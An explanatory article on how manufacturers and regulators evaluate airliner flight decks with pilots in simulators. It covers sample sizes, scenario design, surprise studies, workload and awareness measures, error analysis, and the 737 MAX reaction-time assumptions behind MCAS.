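Small samples are poor evidence that an error is rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one crew in a thousand will make a particular error, a manufacturer would need to test about 3,000 crews, far more than any simulator programme uses, and see none of them make it. In its guidance on crew error, EASA accepts that no validated method can reliably predict how probable such errors are.

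Engineers also have to avoid dismissing a failure because only one crew had it. That crew may have had a weak pilot, cooperated poorly or been badly trained, and Cardosi and colleagues report that FAA training evaluations have relied on undocumented expert judgement to discount such results. But if a problem that affects one crew in ten appears at all among five crews, there is an 80% chance that it appears in only one of them.

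### Why the numbers stay small

GAMA cites cost and scheduling difficulty as reasons for small groups. Airline pilots have rosters to fly, and each participant needs training on an aircraft that may not have been built yet. The manufacturer also has to trust people from outside the company with an unannounced design.

It also lists risks to the pilots. Repeated emergencies are tiring and can leave a pilot disoriented or less confident. Pilots may also carry a habit back to their daily flying. For example, a pilot who spends two days practising a response for a new airliner might use it the following week on another type, where it is wrong.

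The risks to pilots justify limiting how many emergencies each person flies, but they do not justify using few participants. A manufacturer concerned about these risks could invite more crews for shorter sessions. The main obstacles are money and time, since every extra crew needs its own training.

The FAA's training evaluations face the same limits. According to Cardosi and colleagues, the board usually tests two or three crews in addition to FAA pilots. The researchers oppose a proposal to fix the number of flights in advance, because the board needs to suit its tests to the complexity of each project. They also note that results vary more when the pilots are more varied, so more pilots are needed to see a reliable pattern. Manufacturers that follow GAMA's advice on variety while staying at three to five crews will see a wider range of behaviour, but they will often have only one or two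 pilots of each kind, too few to tell whether a difference comes from experience, language or chance.

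## From first mock-up to final simulator test

A manufacturer can put only a few crews through full simulated flights, so it tries to find most of the problems before those tests. If two pilots misread a label in a mock-up on a laptop, an engineer can fix it in an afternoon, but fixing it in a finished aircraft costs far more and there are fewer ways to do it.

*Best Practices for Evaluating Flight Deck Interfaces for Transport Category Aircraft*, a NASA report by Billman, Mumaw and Feary (2019), divides evaluation into four stages: design review, prototypes, simulator and flight test. The research followed a review of accidents and incidents in which crews lost track of the aircraft's attitude (its pitch and bank) or of its speed and height. Engineers test in the early stages to find and fix problems, and towards the end to confirm that the finished product works. The stages overlap, so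 a weather display may already be in the simulator while the menu next to it exists only on paper.

### Design review

At first the engineers have only drawings, written descriptions and perhaps a chart of the menus, which they ask experts to inspect. A good inspector understands both aviation and human factors and had no part in the design, because people who see a flaw every day stop noticing it. Billman and colleagues say that three inspectors often find many more problems than one, especially if they have different backgrounds.

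One method is a walk-through. The team draws a grid with scenarios along the top and possible problems down the side, such as missing information or an unclear label. An inspector works through each scenario step by step and notes where any of the problems could arise. A second pass, following one problem at a time through all the scenarios, can catch things the first pass missed. The completed grid also helps engineers choose which scenarios to fly later.

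Inspectors can also list the information a task requires and check whether the design supplies it or leaves the pilot to work it out. To plan a descent, for example, a pilot needs to know how far from the airport to begin. Pilots commonly estimate this by allowing three nautical miles for every 1,000 feet of descent, but the flight deck could calculate the distance and account for the wind.

Engineers can still change almost anything at this stage, since they only have to edit a document. But they can't find out how much a busy pilot will notice. People can look straight at something and miss it because they are looking for something else. Experts do this too, and they tend to overestimate what other people will see. Before the Strasbourg accident, an inspector checking the A320's descent window on paper could have confirmed that the mode label was there, but not that a busy pilot would notice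 it.

### Mock-ups and part-task prototypes

Engineers can start measuring performance once people have something to use. A mock-up may be just a full-size panel, which is enough to check whether a short pilot can reach the switches. A part-task prototype reproduces one piece of the flight deck in enough detail for one task. It can be as simple as simulator screenshots with a new indicator pasted in, shown with ordinary presentation software.

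The tasks are small. Participants might read an altitude from a new display, or press one of two buttons whenever the aircraft strays more than 100 feet above or below its target. Pilots might look at a series of weather images and explain what they would do. People who have never flown can help test whether a number is legible, but engineers need pilots to test whether a display helps someone predict what the aircraft will do next.

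A small change in the instructions changes what the test measures. If participants know they will have to report the airspeed, engineers learn how easily they can find it. Engineers can test whether participants notice the airspeed unprompted by removing the display before asking for it. They need to test alerts without advance notice, because alerts have to work on people who aren't looking for them. They also need to display unusual values, because an experienced pilot can often guess a typical one without reading the display.

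Short tests ease the problem of small samples. One person can try two menu layouts many times in a session, and twenty pilots might each spare 15 minutes, especially if the engineers bring a laptop to their airline. Labels, colours, menus and the wording of alerts are still easy to change at this stage. But a prototype of a single display can't show whether a pilot will notice a change on it while talking to a controller, or whether a word on it means something different on the next panel.

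### The engineering simulator

In the simulator, pilots use the new equipment together with the rest of the flight deck, and the simulated aircraft responds to what they do. Billman and colleagues advise using the simplest simulator that can answer the question, and think several modest tests may work better than one large one. They also recommend including less expert pilots, who tend to reveal hidden problems sooner.

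Engineers look especially at edge cases, which are unusual combinations of conditions. Even if each item has passed its own prototype test, one alarm may drown out another, or a failure may require a screen that the crew has set up for another purpose.

Some tests also need motion, because a touchscreen that works well on a desk may be hard to use in rough air. The avionics maker Honeywell therefore built a moving simulator in Brno, Czech Republic, that reproduces turbulence from real flight data. According to Honeywell's *Advancing Flight Deck Innovation Through Human Centric Simulation*, the company can use the simulator for early prototypes, and in 2026 it ran its first evaluation there for certification credit, with a regulator watching. The facility has stations for an air traffic controller and observers, and a separate room for regulators.

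At this stage engineers can still rewrite software and checklists fairly easily, but moving a physical control is harder because it can mean redesigning the panel around it.

### Writing a scenario

The engineers begin a scenario with a question, such as whether a crew will notice that the autothrottle has disconnected. They then write a flight that gives the crew no particular reason to think about the autothrottle.

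Mike Gillen, a United Airlines captain and human factors researcher, wrote two flight scenarios for a study described in *Training for Startle* (Jackman, 2017). In the first, a crew on its way to Newark had to circle because the weather had unexpectedly worsened. By the time the crew was free to land, it had about 55 minutes of fuel left. During the approach, a landing gear warning forced it to climb away. Each event was plausible, and the pressure came from having less and less time.

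In Gillen's other scenario, the crew was cruising at high altitude and steering around storms when ice blocked the airspeed sensors. The automatic flight system disengaged and the crew briefly saw a stall indication. Gillen modelled the failures on accidents such as Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The storms gave the crew something else to deal with and made the ice believable.

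Someone also has to play the air traffic controller. A script lets that person give every crew the same instructions at the same point, which makes the crews easier to compare. The instructions can also be part of the test. For example, a late change of altitude may require the crew to select a different mode while it is busy.

A simulated failure needs a trigger. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tied the trigger to the progress of the flight. In one scenario, an engine failed five seconds after the aircraft reached 900 feet. In another, a wing flap stuck when the pilot selected a particular setting. Slow and fast pilots therefore met the failure in similar circumstances, which would not have happened if it had come after a fixed number of minutes.

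It is hard to stop crews expecting trouble in a simulator, because airline pilots go there largely to practise dealing with it. Chen and colleagues included two uneventful flights among their eight and varied the order from pilot to pilot. The pilots also had to do a listening task around the time of each failure and might have learned to treat it as a warning, so the researchers sometimes ran the task when no failure was coming. Engineers can also lead a crew to expect one kind of event and then test another.

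Billman and colleagues point out that a pilot's first, unexpected encounter with an event may show normal performance, while later encounters show the best the pilot can do. They consider short scenarios efficient for narrow questions but often unsuitable for testing surprise, because participants soon expect the event. Failures are harder to anticipate during a long flight, but long flights take more simulator time. If the crew struggles after several events, engineers may also have to run further tests to find out which one caused the difficulty.

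### How much surprise matters

Hiding a failure is worth the trouble only if crews respond differently when they don't expect it. Crews do report being surprised. *Human Factors Associated with Startle and Surprise Events in Aviation* (2026) found words related to startle or surprise in 2,642 (6.8%) of 38,655 confidential US reports from 2012 to 2022. People choose whether to file these reports, so the figure does not show how often crews are surprised in service.

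Gillen's study tested whether brief training could help. Forty volunteer crews from a major US airline each flew one of his two scenarios in a full flight simulator. About half first received a briefing and an hour's practice, in which they learned to put the nose on the horizon, set the power to 80%, level the wings and only then analyse the problem. Each crew received a score from 1 (losing the aircraft) to 5, with 3 as the FAA's standard for an airline transport pilot.

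| Scenario | Untrained crews, average score | Trained crews, average score |
|---|---|---|
| High altitude, blocked airspeed sensors | 2.67 (9 crews) | 3.72 (11 crews) |
| Low altitude, landing gear warning | 2.60 (10 crews) | 3.70 (10 crews) |

Training raised scores by about one point in both scenarios. With so few crews, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.8 points, a range calculated from the averages and spreads that Jackman reports. Every crew eventually recovered. The untrained crews scored below the standard on average, but the shortfall is small enough to be due to chance.

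*Startle and Surprise Effect Management*, from the European regulator EASA, summarises a study in which pilots who had learned a technique for handling surprise were better at gathering information after an unexpected event. Simulator coaching combined with classroom teaching worked better than classroom teaching alone.

Gillen's result supports GAMA's warning that training can spoil a test. Both groups had the same aircraft and the same failure, yet an hour of preparation made a clear difference. Gillen did not test how long the benefit lasts. He also did not warn any crew about the failure, so his scores can't show how much surprise itself worsened performance.

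Chen and colleagues tried to measure that effect more directly and separated startle from surprise. Startle is a bodily stress reaction to a sudden, intense event that may be a threat. Surprise comes from an event that doesn't fit expectations. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew eight short flights alone in a moving simulator of a light twin-propeller aircraft at Delft University of Technology. While flying, they listened to numbers and clicked a button once for odd and twice for even. Slower clicks presumably meant they had less mental capacity to spare. After each flight, they rated their startle and surprise from 1 to 5.

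| Event | Average startle | Average surprise | Slower to answer than on the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | 2.76 | 4.01 | 0.46 s |
| Flap stuck on one side | 2.63 | 4.22 | 0.33 s |
| Cargo shifts backwards | 2.58 | 4.09 | 0.33 s |
| False stall alarm | 2.85 | 4.32 | 0.29 s |
| Main display goes black | 2.07 | 3.94 | 0.17 s |
| Lightning strike | 3.28 | 3.44 | 0.12 s |
| Normal take-off | 1.17 | 1.91 | 0.13 s |
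| Normal landing | 1.29 | 1.82 | 0.09 s |

After the researchers allowed for differences between pilots and between events, answers were 0.049 seconds slower for each extra point in the startle rating, or about 0.2 seconds slower at the highest possible rating than at the lowest. Surprise had no detectable effect of its own.

The kind of event mattered more. Lightning startled the pilots most but hardly slowed them. The three events at the top of the table slowed them most, and all three pushed the aircraft off its path and left the pilot to correct it. More surprising events also tended to be more startling, so surprise and startle are hard to separate with only eight scenarios. Chen and colleagues suspect that their surprising events were too easy to make sense of. The pilots had also heard definitions of startle and surprise before they flew, so they had some idea of what was coming.

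The clicking task can't show whether a surprised crew would choose the wrong checklist or misread a mode. In a flight deck evaluation, the fraction-of-a-second delay matters less than whether the crew works out what has happened. In Gillen's high-altitude scenario, identifying the problem mattered most to how well a crew did. A crew that knows which failure is coming has already identified the problem before the flight starts.

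### The Boeing 777-9 programme

Crews of the 777-9 have to learn several new features, including large touchscreens and a control for the folding wingtips. The wingtips fold so the aircraft can fit existing airport gates, and the crew must be able to see at a glance whether they are folded, moving or extended.

Boeing evaluated the flight deck in four phases over three years. It tested for a total of 118 days in Dubai, Frankfurt, Gatwick, Hong Kong, Miami, Seattle and Singapore. Boeing has described only the fourth phase in any detail.

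For that phase, crews from five airlines came to Boeing's engineering simulator in Seattle. Some scenarios ran from gate to gate, and others covered only the part of a flight that mattered for one feature. The crews did not know what Boeing was testing, and some flights included malfunctions. Boeing (2026) reports that the FAA and EASA qualified 777-9 simulators at Gatwick in February 2026, but those are for training.

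Boeing's staff spent months on the scenarios. Technical pilots with airline experience helped make them feel like ordinary passenger flights, and an engineer played the air traffic controller. The team rehearsed for 800 hours in more than 150 planning sessions. During the flights, observers wrote more than 10,000 notes on what the pilots decided and how they used the equipment.

According to Boeing, the crews responded appropriately to the malfunctions, followed the checklists and landed safely. The company has not published error rates or a list of changes to the flight deck. A crew can land safely after misreading an alert, spending two minutes on the wrong page and then catching the mistake. The observers' notes should record such recoveries, which would be better evidence about the design than the landing itself.

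Boeing's flight deck engineering manager called the fourth phase "the graduation event", which fits the NASA idea of a late test that confirms a finished design. Good results could mean that the first three phases had found the problems and Boeing had fixed them, or that the scenarios were too easy. Boeing hasn't published a list of the problems found in each phase or the number of crews that flew each scenario, both of which would help outsiders tell the difference.

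### Airbus and Cathay Pacific

In 2017, before the 737 MAX accidents, Airbus invited Cathay Pacific crews to fly its simulators while it prepared the A350-1000 for service. The airline flew the smaller A350-900 and had ordered the new version. Airbus says they were the first customer pilots to fly its simulators during a test campaign.

The simulator sessions lasted three days, but the team took about a month to prepare them and about another month to analyse the results. If more crews flew the same scenarios, they would need more simulator time and analysis, but much of the preparation would already be done.

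Airbus said its own pilots "tend to operate as experts" because they know its products so well. Airline pilots work under their own company's procedures and time pressure, and they used some systems differently, especially for tasks at the start and end of a flight. One of the main differences was in how an airline decides whether an aircraft with a reported fault can depart again, and Airbus changed a procedure as a result. A simulator session that covered only in-flight emergencies would probably have missed this difference.

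The campaign was much smaller than Boeing's and had a different purpose. Airbus wanted the aircraft to be ready for its customers, and it didn't present the sessions as evidence for certification. It found them useful enough to plan at least two campaigns a year for the A350 and to recommend them to its other programmes. Neither company gave figures for how often crews made mistakes.

### Data for the regulator

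Before the final simulator tests, the manufacturer and the regulator need to agree on what counts as success. If they choose the standard after seeing the results, they may be tempted to choose one that the flight deck has already met. Billman and colleagues recommend fixing the number of participants in advance. They also prefer setting a limit that nearly every pilot must meet over using an average, since a good average can hide one pilot who never noticed the problem.

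Flight testing comes last and should reveal no new human factors problems if the earlier stages have worked. The 777-9 is now at this stage. In mid-2026 Boeing expected certification before the end of the year (*FAA advances Boeing 777X certification as widebody nears commercial service*, Military & Aerospace Electronics). In September Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said the work could run into 2027 because of an engine problem (*Boeing Won’t Increase MAX Production Rate Again This Year, Ortberg Says*, AviationPros, 2026).

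In late October, Boeing still planned to deliver the first 777X in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing books 300 commercial aircraft orders in 3Q2026* (2026). In November, Aviation Week's podcast *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* described certification as heading for another delay. Emirates, which has ordered 270 aircraft of the 777X family, now expects its first deliveries only at the end of 2027, according to Flightlevel's *Emirates verwacht eerste B777-9 pas eind 2027* (2026).

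In October the FAA certified the 737 MAX 10. According to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, it is the first airliner to go through the full requirements of the 2020 Act, including those on human factors. Boeing considers the 777-9 its first airplane to use airline pilots' simulator sessions as evidence, so the MAX 10's approval suggests that a manufacturer can satisfy the Act without such evidence.

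## What is recorded during a simulator session

Engineers usually record a simulator session by filming the crew, saving the simulator's data, writing notes and asking the pilots for ratings. They need several measures because any one alone can make a flight deck look better or worse than it is.

### Completed tasks and errors

Before the session, engineers list the actions they expect from the crew, such as opening the right checklist or setting a new altitude. They then mark each action as done, late, wrong or missing. The list has to fit the situation, since the FAA describes human error as a departure from what is correct "in some context". For example, a crew that skips a step because the weather has changed may have made a good decision.

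An evaluation that only counts landings can score a wrong decision as a success, because sometimes the pilot should climb away instead. *Use of a Monocular and Binocular Head-Worn Display* (Newton, Greenlee and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 48 airline captains in a Boeing 737 simulator. It compared a head-up display, a transparent screen that lays flight symbols over the view outside, with a headset that showed the same symbols to one eye or to both. In some approaches through thick fog, the flight director failed, leaving the pilot with too little guidance to land safely. The pilot landed anyway in 40 of the 126 such approaches that the researchers analysed.

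A missing action is ambiguous, because the pilot may not have noticed the problem or may not have known what to do. Billman and colleagues cite a simulator study of mode changes in which a noteworthy number of failures to respond came from pilots who did not know the expected response. A correct action can also be misleading if the pilot took it out of habit.

### Observers and simulator data

An observer can see a pilot hesitate, ask the other pilot a question or reach towards the wrong switch. But observers miss things while they write, so Billman and colleagues advise giving them a short list of events to look for and a quick way to log each one with the time. Video lets somebody else check the notes. If two people score the same recording differently, the list probably isn't clear enough. The usefulness of Boeing's 10,000 notes on the 777-9 depends on how far its observers agreed on what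 to write down.

The simulator records the aircraft's position, speed and system states, along with the pilots' inputs. From this log, engineers can work out how long the aircraft stayed more than 200 feet from its assigned altitude, or how long a pilot took to correct a smaller deviation. If a correction took 20 seconds, the log doesn't show whether the pilot missed the deviation or was dealing with something more urgent. To find out, engineers have to match the log with the video and notes, so all the recordings need to use the same clock.

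Precise data can also reveal differences too small to matter. In the headset study, pilots' airspeed error at the start of the runway was on average 1.18 knots larger with the one-eye version than with the two-eye version. The difference was statistically significant, but Newton and colleagues did not consider it operationally significant.

### Workload ratings

According to Muir and Elwell's *The Assessment of Workload in Helicopters*, test pilots first rated workload by adapting the Cooper-Harper scale, which describes how hard an aircraft is to control. The Bedford scale keeps the Cooper-Harper decision tree. The pilot answers up to three questions: whether it was possible to complete the task, whether the workload was tolerable, and whether it was satisfactory without being reduced. The answers lead to a band of ratings, and the pilot picks a number within it based on how much capacity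 was left for other tasks.

| Bedford rating | What the pilot reports |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Satisfactory workload, with enough spare capacity for additional tasks |
| 4–6 | Tolerable workload, but too little spare capacity to give additional tasks the attention they need |
| 7–9 | Intolerable workload, with little or no spare capacity |
| 10 | The pilot had to abandon the task |

Engineers often treat the workload rating bands as a standard. *Beyond Bedford; Development of a Two-Dimensional Pilot Workload Rating Scale* (2018) equates ratings of 1 to 3 with "desirable", 4 to 6 with "adequate" and 7 to 10 with "unacceptable", but presents this as an assumption. Averaging the ratings can hide a problem. If one pilot gives a 2 and another an 8, the average of 5 is "adequate", although the rating of 8 is "unacceptable".

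The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988, breaks workload into six parts: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. The pilot rates each from 0 to 100. Performance runs from perfect at 0 to failure at 100, so a high number is bad on every scale.

The pilot also sees the six parts in pairs and chooses the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. Six items make 15 pairs. The weight of each part is the number of times the pilot chose it, from 0 to 5, and the six weights add up to 15. With ratings *r* and weights *w*, the score is:

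score = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15

Suppose a pilot tries two layouts for the fuel display. Layout A spreads the figures over three pages, so the pilot has to remember them and add them up. Layout B puts them on one touchscreen page that disappears after a few seconds, so the pilot has to hurry and keep reaching forward to bring it back. The ratings below are invented, and the weights are the same for both layouts.

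| Part | Weight | Layout A rating | Layout A weighted | Layout B rating | Layout B weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 80 | 400 | 40 | 200 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 4 | 30 | 120 | 80 | 320 |
| Performance | 2 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Effort | 3 | 50 | 150 | 50 | 150 |
| Frustration | 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 15 | | 770 | | 770 |

Both layouts score 770 / 15, or 51.3, so engineers can only tell from the separate ratings that each needs a different fix. The computer should add up the fuel in layout A, and the page should stay on the screen in layout B. The weights also removed the extra reaching from the score, because this pilot never chose physical demand in a pair. A plain average of the six ratings would be 40 for layout A and 50 for layout B.

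Something similar happened on a smaller scale when the flight director failed in the headset study. The average scores were almost the same, 35.96 for the two-eye headset and 35.85 for the one-eye headset. Pilots reported slightly more mental demand with two eyes and slightly more effort with one, but the differences were small enough to be chance. The averages left out approaches in which the pilot wrongly landed.

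Workload ratings can miss real difficulty. In the same study, pilots landed farther from the runway's centreline when visibility was worse, but their ratings barely changed. Newton and colleagues suspect that the choice of display affected workload so much that pilots paid less attention to the effect of the fog. Pilots also cannot rate a difficulty they haven't noticed, such as a wrong mode.

### Questions in a frozen simulator

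Engineers can test what pilots know at a given moment by stopping the simulator without warning, blanking the displays and asking them questions. This is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley described in 1995. The questions might cover the current altitude, the active mode and what the aircraft will do next if nobody acts. Engineers then compare the answers with the simulator's log.

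The last kind of question is especially useful for evaluating automation. A pilot can read out a mode's name without understanding it, but needs to understand it to predict that the aircraft will fly through the assigned altitude. Billman and colleagues suggest asking only about information that the new equipment is supposed to provide, because the original method measures a pilot's awareness of the whole situation.

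Freezing the simulator to question the crew interrupts the flight, and a question about the mode prompts them to watch it more closely from then on. Engineers who also want to test how a crew handles a surprise should do so before the first freeze or with another crew.

In another technique, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), engineers time the pilot's answers to questions while the displays stay visible. A quick answer suggests that the pilot already knew the information or could find it easily, but a slow one may only mean that the pilot was busy flying. To make the questions less obvious, the person playing the air traffic controller can ask them as part of a normal radio call.

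### Eye tracking

An eye tracker uses cameras to estimate where a pilot is looking. Engineers can then calculate how long the pilot looked at each display and how quickly the pilot looked at an alert. These measurements help them compare designs. If pilots look at one version of an indicator within two seconds and usually miss another, the first is probably better at attracting attention.

Looking at an instrument doesn't prove that a pilot took in the information, and pilots can also notice a change at the edge of their vision without looking at it. An eye tracker at Strasbourg might have shown both pilots looking at "-33" in the A320's descent window, but not whether they read it as a rate or an angle. Billman and colleagues therefore treat eye tracking as an indirect measure and prefer to ask pilots what they know, or to watch for an action that pilots would take only if they knew.

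### The debriefing

After the flight, engineers ask the crew what happened and why. This is often the only way to learn what a pilot thought an alert meant, or whether a pilot who did nothing knew the correct response. The crew's answers can also suggest changes that the engineers had not considered.

Interviewing the crew after the session is a poor way to find out what they noticed during the flight. Pilots forget quickly when they are busy, and once they know how the flight ended, they may remember understanding the situation sooner than they did. Replaying the video helps them remember but also shows them things they missed, so engineers should ask for the crew's own account first.

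*The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ*, a study of user interfaces, found that people's confidence in their answers, reported during the task, predicted their performance better than ratings they gave afterwards.

### When pilots prefer the display they use less well

Users can perform well with a system they dislike and badly with one they like, as Bailey found in a 1993 review of interface studies. *Naive Realism* (online copy dated 2023) describes a similar pattern in studies for the US Navy. Users strongly preferred realistic-looking displays and predicted that they would do better with them, but did worse.

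Newton and colleagues found that airline captains' ratings of two headsets did not match their measured performance. In some approaches, the captains had to spot an obstruction on the runway and climb away. After the session, they compared the one-eye headset with the two-eye version on a scale from 1 ("much worse") to 5 ("much better"), where 3 meant "about the same". The one-eye version averaged 2.27 for judging whether the runway was safe. Yet with it, the captains began to climb away an average of 456 feet farther from the landing area than with the two-eye version, or about two seconds sooner at a ground speed of 140 knots.

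The researchers think the one-eye version may have helped by leaving the other eye a clear view of the runway. But the captains reported more workload with it on normal approaches, and several wrote that it took more concentration. They may have judged how well they could see the runway partly by how hard the flying felt.

The captains were sometimes right. They rated the two-eye headset worse than the head-up display for the same task, and they responded 450 feet later with it. In ratings given right after each approach with an obstruction, they also scored their own performance slightly worse with the two-eye headset than with the one-eye version, which is closer to what the simulator recorded.

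The advantage of the one-eye headset came from repeated obstructions, which pilots had learned to expect. When an obstruction first appeared, pilots responded at roughly the same point with every display, though there were too few cases for a statistical test. The headset was a general-purpose device whose symbols appeared to float six feet away, so one built for aviation might give different results. Still, an engineer who relied on the questionnaire would have chosen the two-eye version without learning that pilots reacted more slowly with it.

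### Tracing an error to its cause

When a crew makes an error, engineers have to decide whether the design, the training or the scenario caused it. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) describes a method for predicting errors before anyone flies. It does not cover how to analyze observed errors, but it explains how to use them in the prediction, and most of its steps also work for analyzing them.

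If a controller clears a crew to descend and the pilot turns the vertical speed knob without first setting the new altitude, the aircraft starts down with no altitude at which to stop. Engineers first use the video and log to reconstruct what each pilot was doing, what the displays showed and when the crew noticed the mistake.

They then classify the error. One list that GAMA reproduces has 11 types, including failing to carry out a task, doing it too early or too late, using the wrong control and misreading information. In this case, the pilot carried out one task and forgot another. In a predictive analysis, a team of human factors specialists, pilots, system designers and safety engineers considers which of these errors could happen at each step of a task.

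Next, engineers look for the cause. GAMA recommends checking whether the crew was adequately qualified, whether the equipment worked properly and whether the crew followed procedures. If the pilot cannot explain in the debriefing how the two knobs work together, the training may be at fault. If the simulated controller gave an unclear instruction, the scenario may be at fault. If the pilot understood both knobs and the instruction was clear, the design is the most likely cause, especially if the knobs look alike or nothing on the display shows that the target altitude is missing.

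An error often has several causes. GAMA's list of conditions that make errors more likely includes similar controls placed close together, rarely practised tasks, interruptions and time pressure. The last two may come from the script, but they also happen on real flights, so a busy scenario doesn't excuse the design. Engineers can test their explanation by changing one thing, such as the display or the training, and flying the scenario again with new crews.

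The team also rates how severe the consequences of the error could be, using the same hazard classification as for equipment failures. It rates them once without counting any protection against the error and once with the protections included. Without protection, the descent could end in a crash, which is rated catastrophic. With an altitude alert and a second pilot checking the displays, the crew might level off with nothing worse than a sharp increase in workload, which is rated major. GAMA recommends accepting an error made in normal conditions if its severity with protections is major or less.

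The simulator session can show whether the protections that limit the effects of a pilot's error work. If the analysis gives an error a lower severity rating because it relies on the second pilot to catch it, and the second pilot misses it in the session, that rating is in doubt. A switch guard or a distinctively shaped knob does not count towards a lower severity, because it only makes the error less likely. If the result would still be hazardous or catastrophic with all practicable protections in place, the manufacturer can cite such features to argue that the error is no longer expected in service. That will be hard to argue if a trained crew has just made the error in the simulator.

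GAMA's method can cover errors too rare to appear in a few sessions. But GAMA recommends analysing one error at a time, and an accident like Strasbourg usually involves several. An alert that would help a crew recover from one mistake may not help if they are already working through the wrong checklist. Full simulated flights are better for finding such combinations.

### Passing without a numerical threshold

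Section 25.1302 sets no maximum error rate or response time. GAMA's severity limit is one standard the manufacturer and regulator could agree on.

For tasks critical to safety, Billman and colleagues suggest that it may be important for every participant to succeed within a time limit and without unwanted side effects. Another option is to require 95% of pilots to respond within, say, 120 seconds. In a test with five pilots, a single failure would miss that target, because only 80% would have succeeded. A required average of 60 seconds is less strict, since four pilots who took 20, 20, 20 and 180 seconds would meet it.

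Manufacturers can also compare the new design with an aircraft already in service, which is useful for difficult tasks that nobody performs perfectly. But if the older display misleads crews, a new one can match it and still be poor.

A single failure in a small group is the hardest case to interpret. If one crew out of four has a serious problem, Billman and colleagues note, it could be an outlier or a sign that a quarter of all crews would have it. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from under 1% to about 81%, which does little to settle the question. They consider how to set criteria for such cases an open question.

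Because the count is such weak evidence, the regulator has to rely on the explanation of the error. Unless the manufacturer can say what was unusual about that crew and why such crews won't fly the aircraft, it is safer to treat the failure as a design problem until more crews have flown the scenario.

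## Reaction times and the 737 MAX simulator tests

Parts of certification depend on how quickly pilots respond to a failure. For any system failure that pilots would have to correct, engineers must estimate how far the aircraft will stray before the pilots respond. For one such failure on the 737 MAX, Boeing assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds. The crews of two flights did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and both aircraft crashed.

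### Where the four seconds came from

Response time has two parts. Recognition time is how long a pilot takes to notice a failure, and reaction time is how long the pilot then takes to make the first corrective action. FAA flight-test guidance commonly allows one second for recognition and one to three seconds for reaction, depending on the phase of flight.

The FAA wrote these figures for test pilots, who know which failure is coming and could correct it at once. The FAA asks them to wait so that the test shows what the aircraft does in the meantime.

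After the second MAX crash, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of its own staff, NASA experts and members from nine foreign aviation authorities. According to the panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), manufacturers seemed to treat the test pilots' delay as a prediction that line pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

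The panel found no studies that supported the figures. The three-second figure dates back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Today's automation is more reliable, so crews may watch it less closely, and the automation can also hide a failure for a while. In FAA experiments, private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions.

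The panel also cited *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013), which tested 18 airline pilots on three abnormal events used in regular airline training. Each pilot faced the events both in the familiar way and unexpectedly. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike in the familiar version, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the events came unexpectedly. The panel noted that recognition and reaction times were substantially longer than the FAA's figures even when the pilots expected the event.

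Four seconds is still a reasonable estimate for some failures, such as those that an alert identified in the Shanghai simulator study. The MAX crews, however, had several alerts at once, and none of them identified the system pushing the nose down.

### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, in redesigned housings. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wings and the oncoming air), the engines and housings tend to push the nose up further. If the angle becomes too steep, the wings stall and lose much of their lift. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control computer, to counter this nose-up tendency.

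MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. It took the angle of attack from one sensor, although the aircraft had two. When the reading passed a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer at the tail to push the nose down, and when the reading fell, it moved the stabilizer back. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel. But if the reading was still high, MCAS started again five seconds after they used the switches.

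A sensor stuck at a high reading would therefore keep triggering MCAS, which would push the nose down again after each correction by the pilot. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether a single sensor failure could cause trouble, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by its Democratic staff.

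Boeing originally limited MCAS to high speeds and to 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near the stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. On the day the change was approved, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual and training. Most MAX pilots learned of MCAS only after the first crash.

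### The stabilizer after four seconds and after ten

MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so one activation took about 9.3 seconds to reach its 2.5-degree limit. The table compares an MCAS activation with a runaway at the same speed that continues until a pilot stops it.

| Time until the pilot stops it | One MCAS activation, limit 2.5° | Runaway with no limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.27° | 0.27° |
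| 4 s | 1.08° | 1.08° |
| 7 s | 1.89° | 1.89° |
| 10 s | 2.50° | 2.70° |
| 16 s | 2.50° | 4.32° |

A pilot who stops MCAS after four seconds has to undo about 1.1 degrees of stabilizer movement, which Boeing expected to be easy. After ten seconds, MCAS has moved the stabilizer by its full amount, more than twice as far. Response time mattered far less before Boeing raised the limit from 0.6 degrees, because MCAS would have stopped by itself after about two seconds at that rate.

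Pilots can hold the nose up against the stabilizer by pulling the control column, but the force they need grows with each stabilizer movement they don't correct. According to the House Transportation Committee, Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the column became too heavy to move after two uncountered activations.

Boeing moved the stabilizer only 0.6 degrees when it checked that pilots could control the aircraft out of trim, with the stabilizer in the wrong position for steady flight. This was based on three seconds of movement at 0.2 degrees per second, the rate of the ordinary electric trim. Three seconds at the MCAS rate would have moved it 0.81 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review questioned the use of a fixed three seconds for systems that move the trim automatically.

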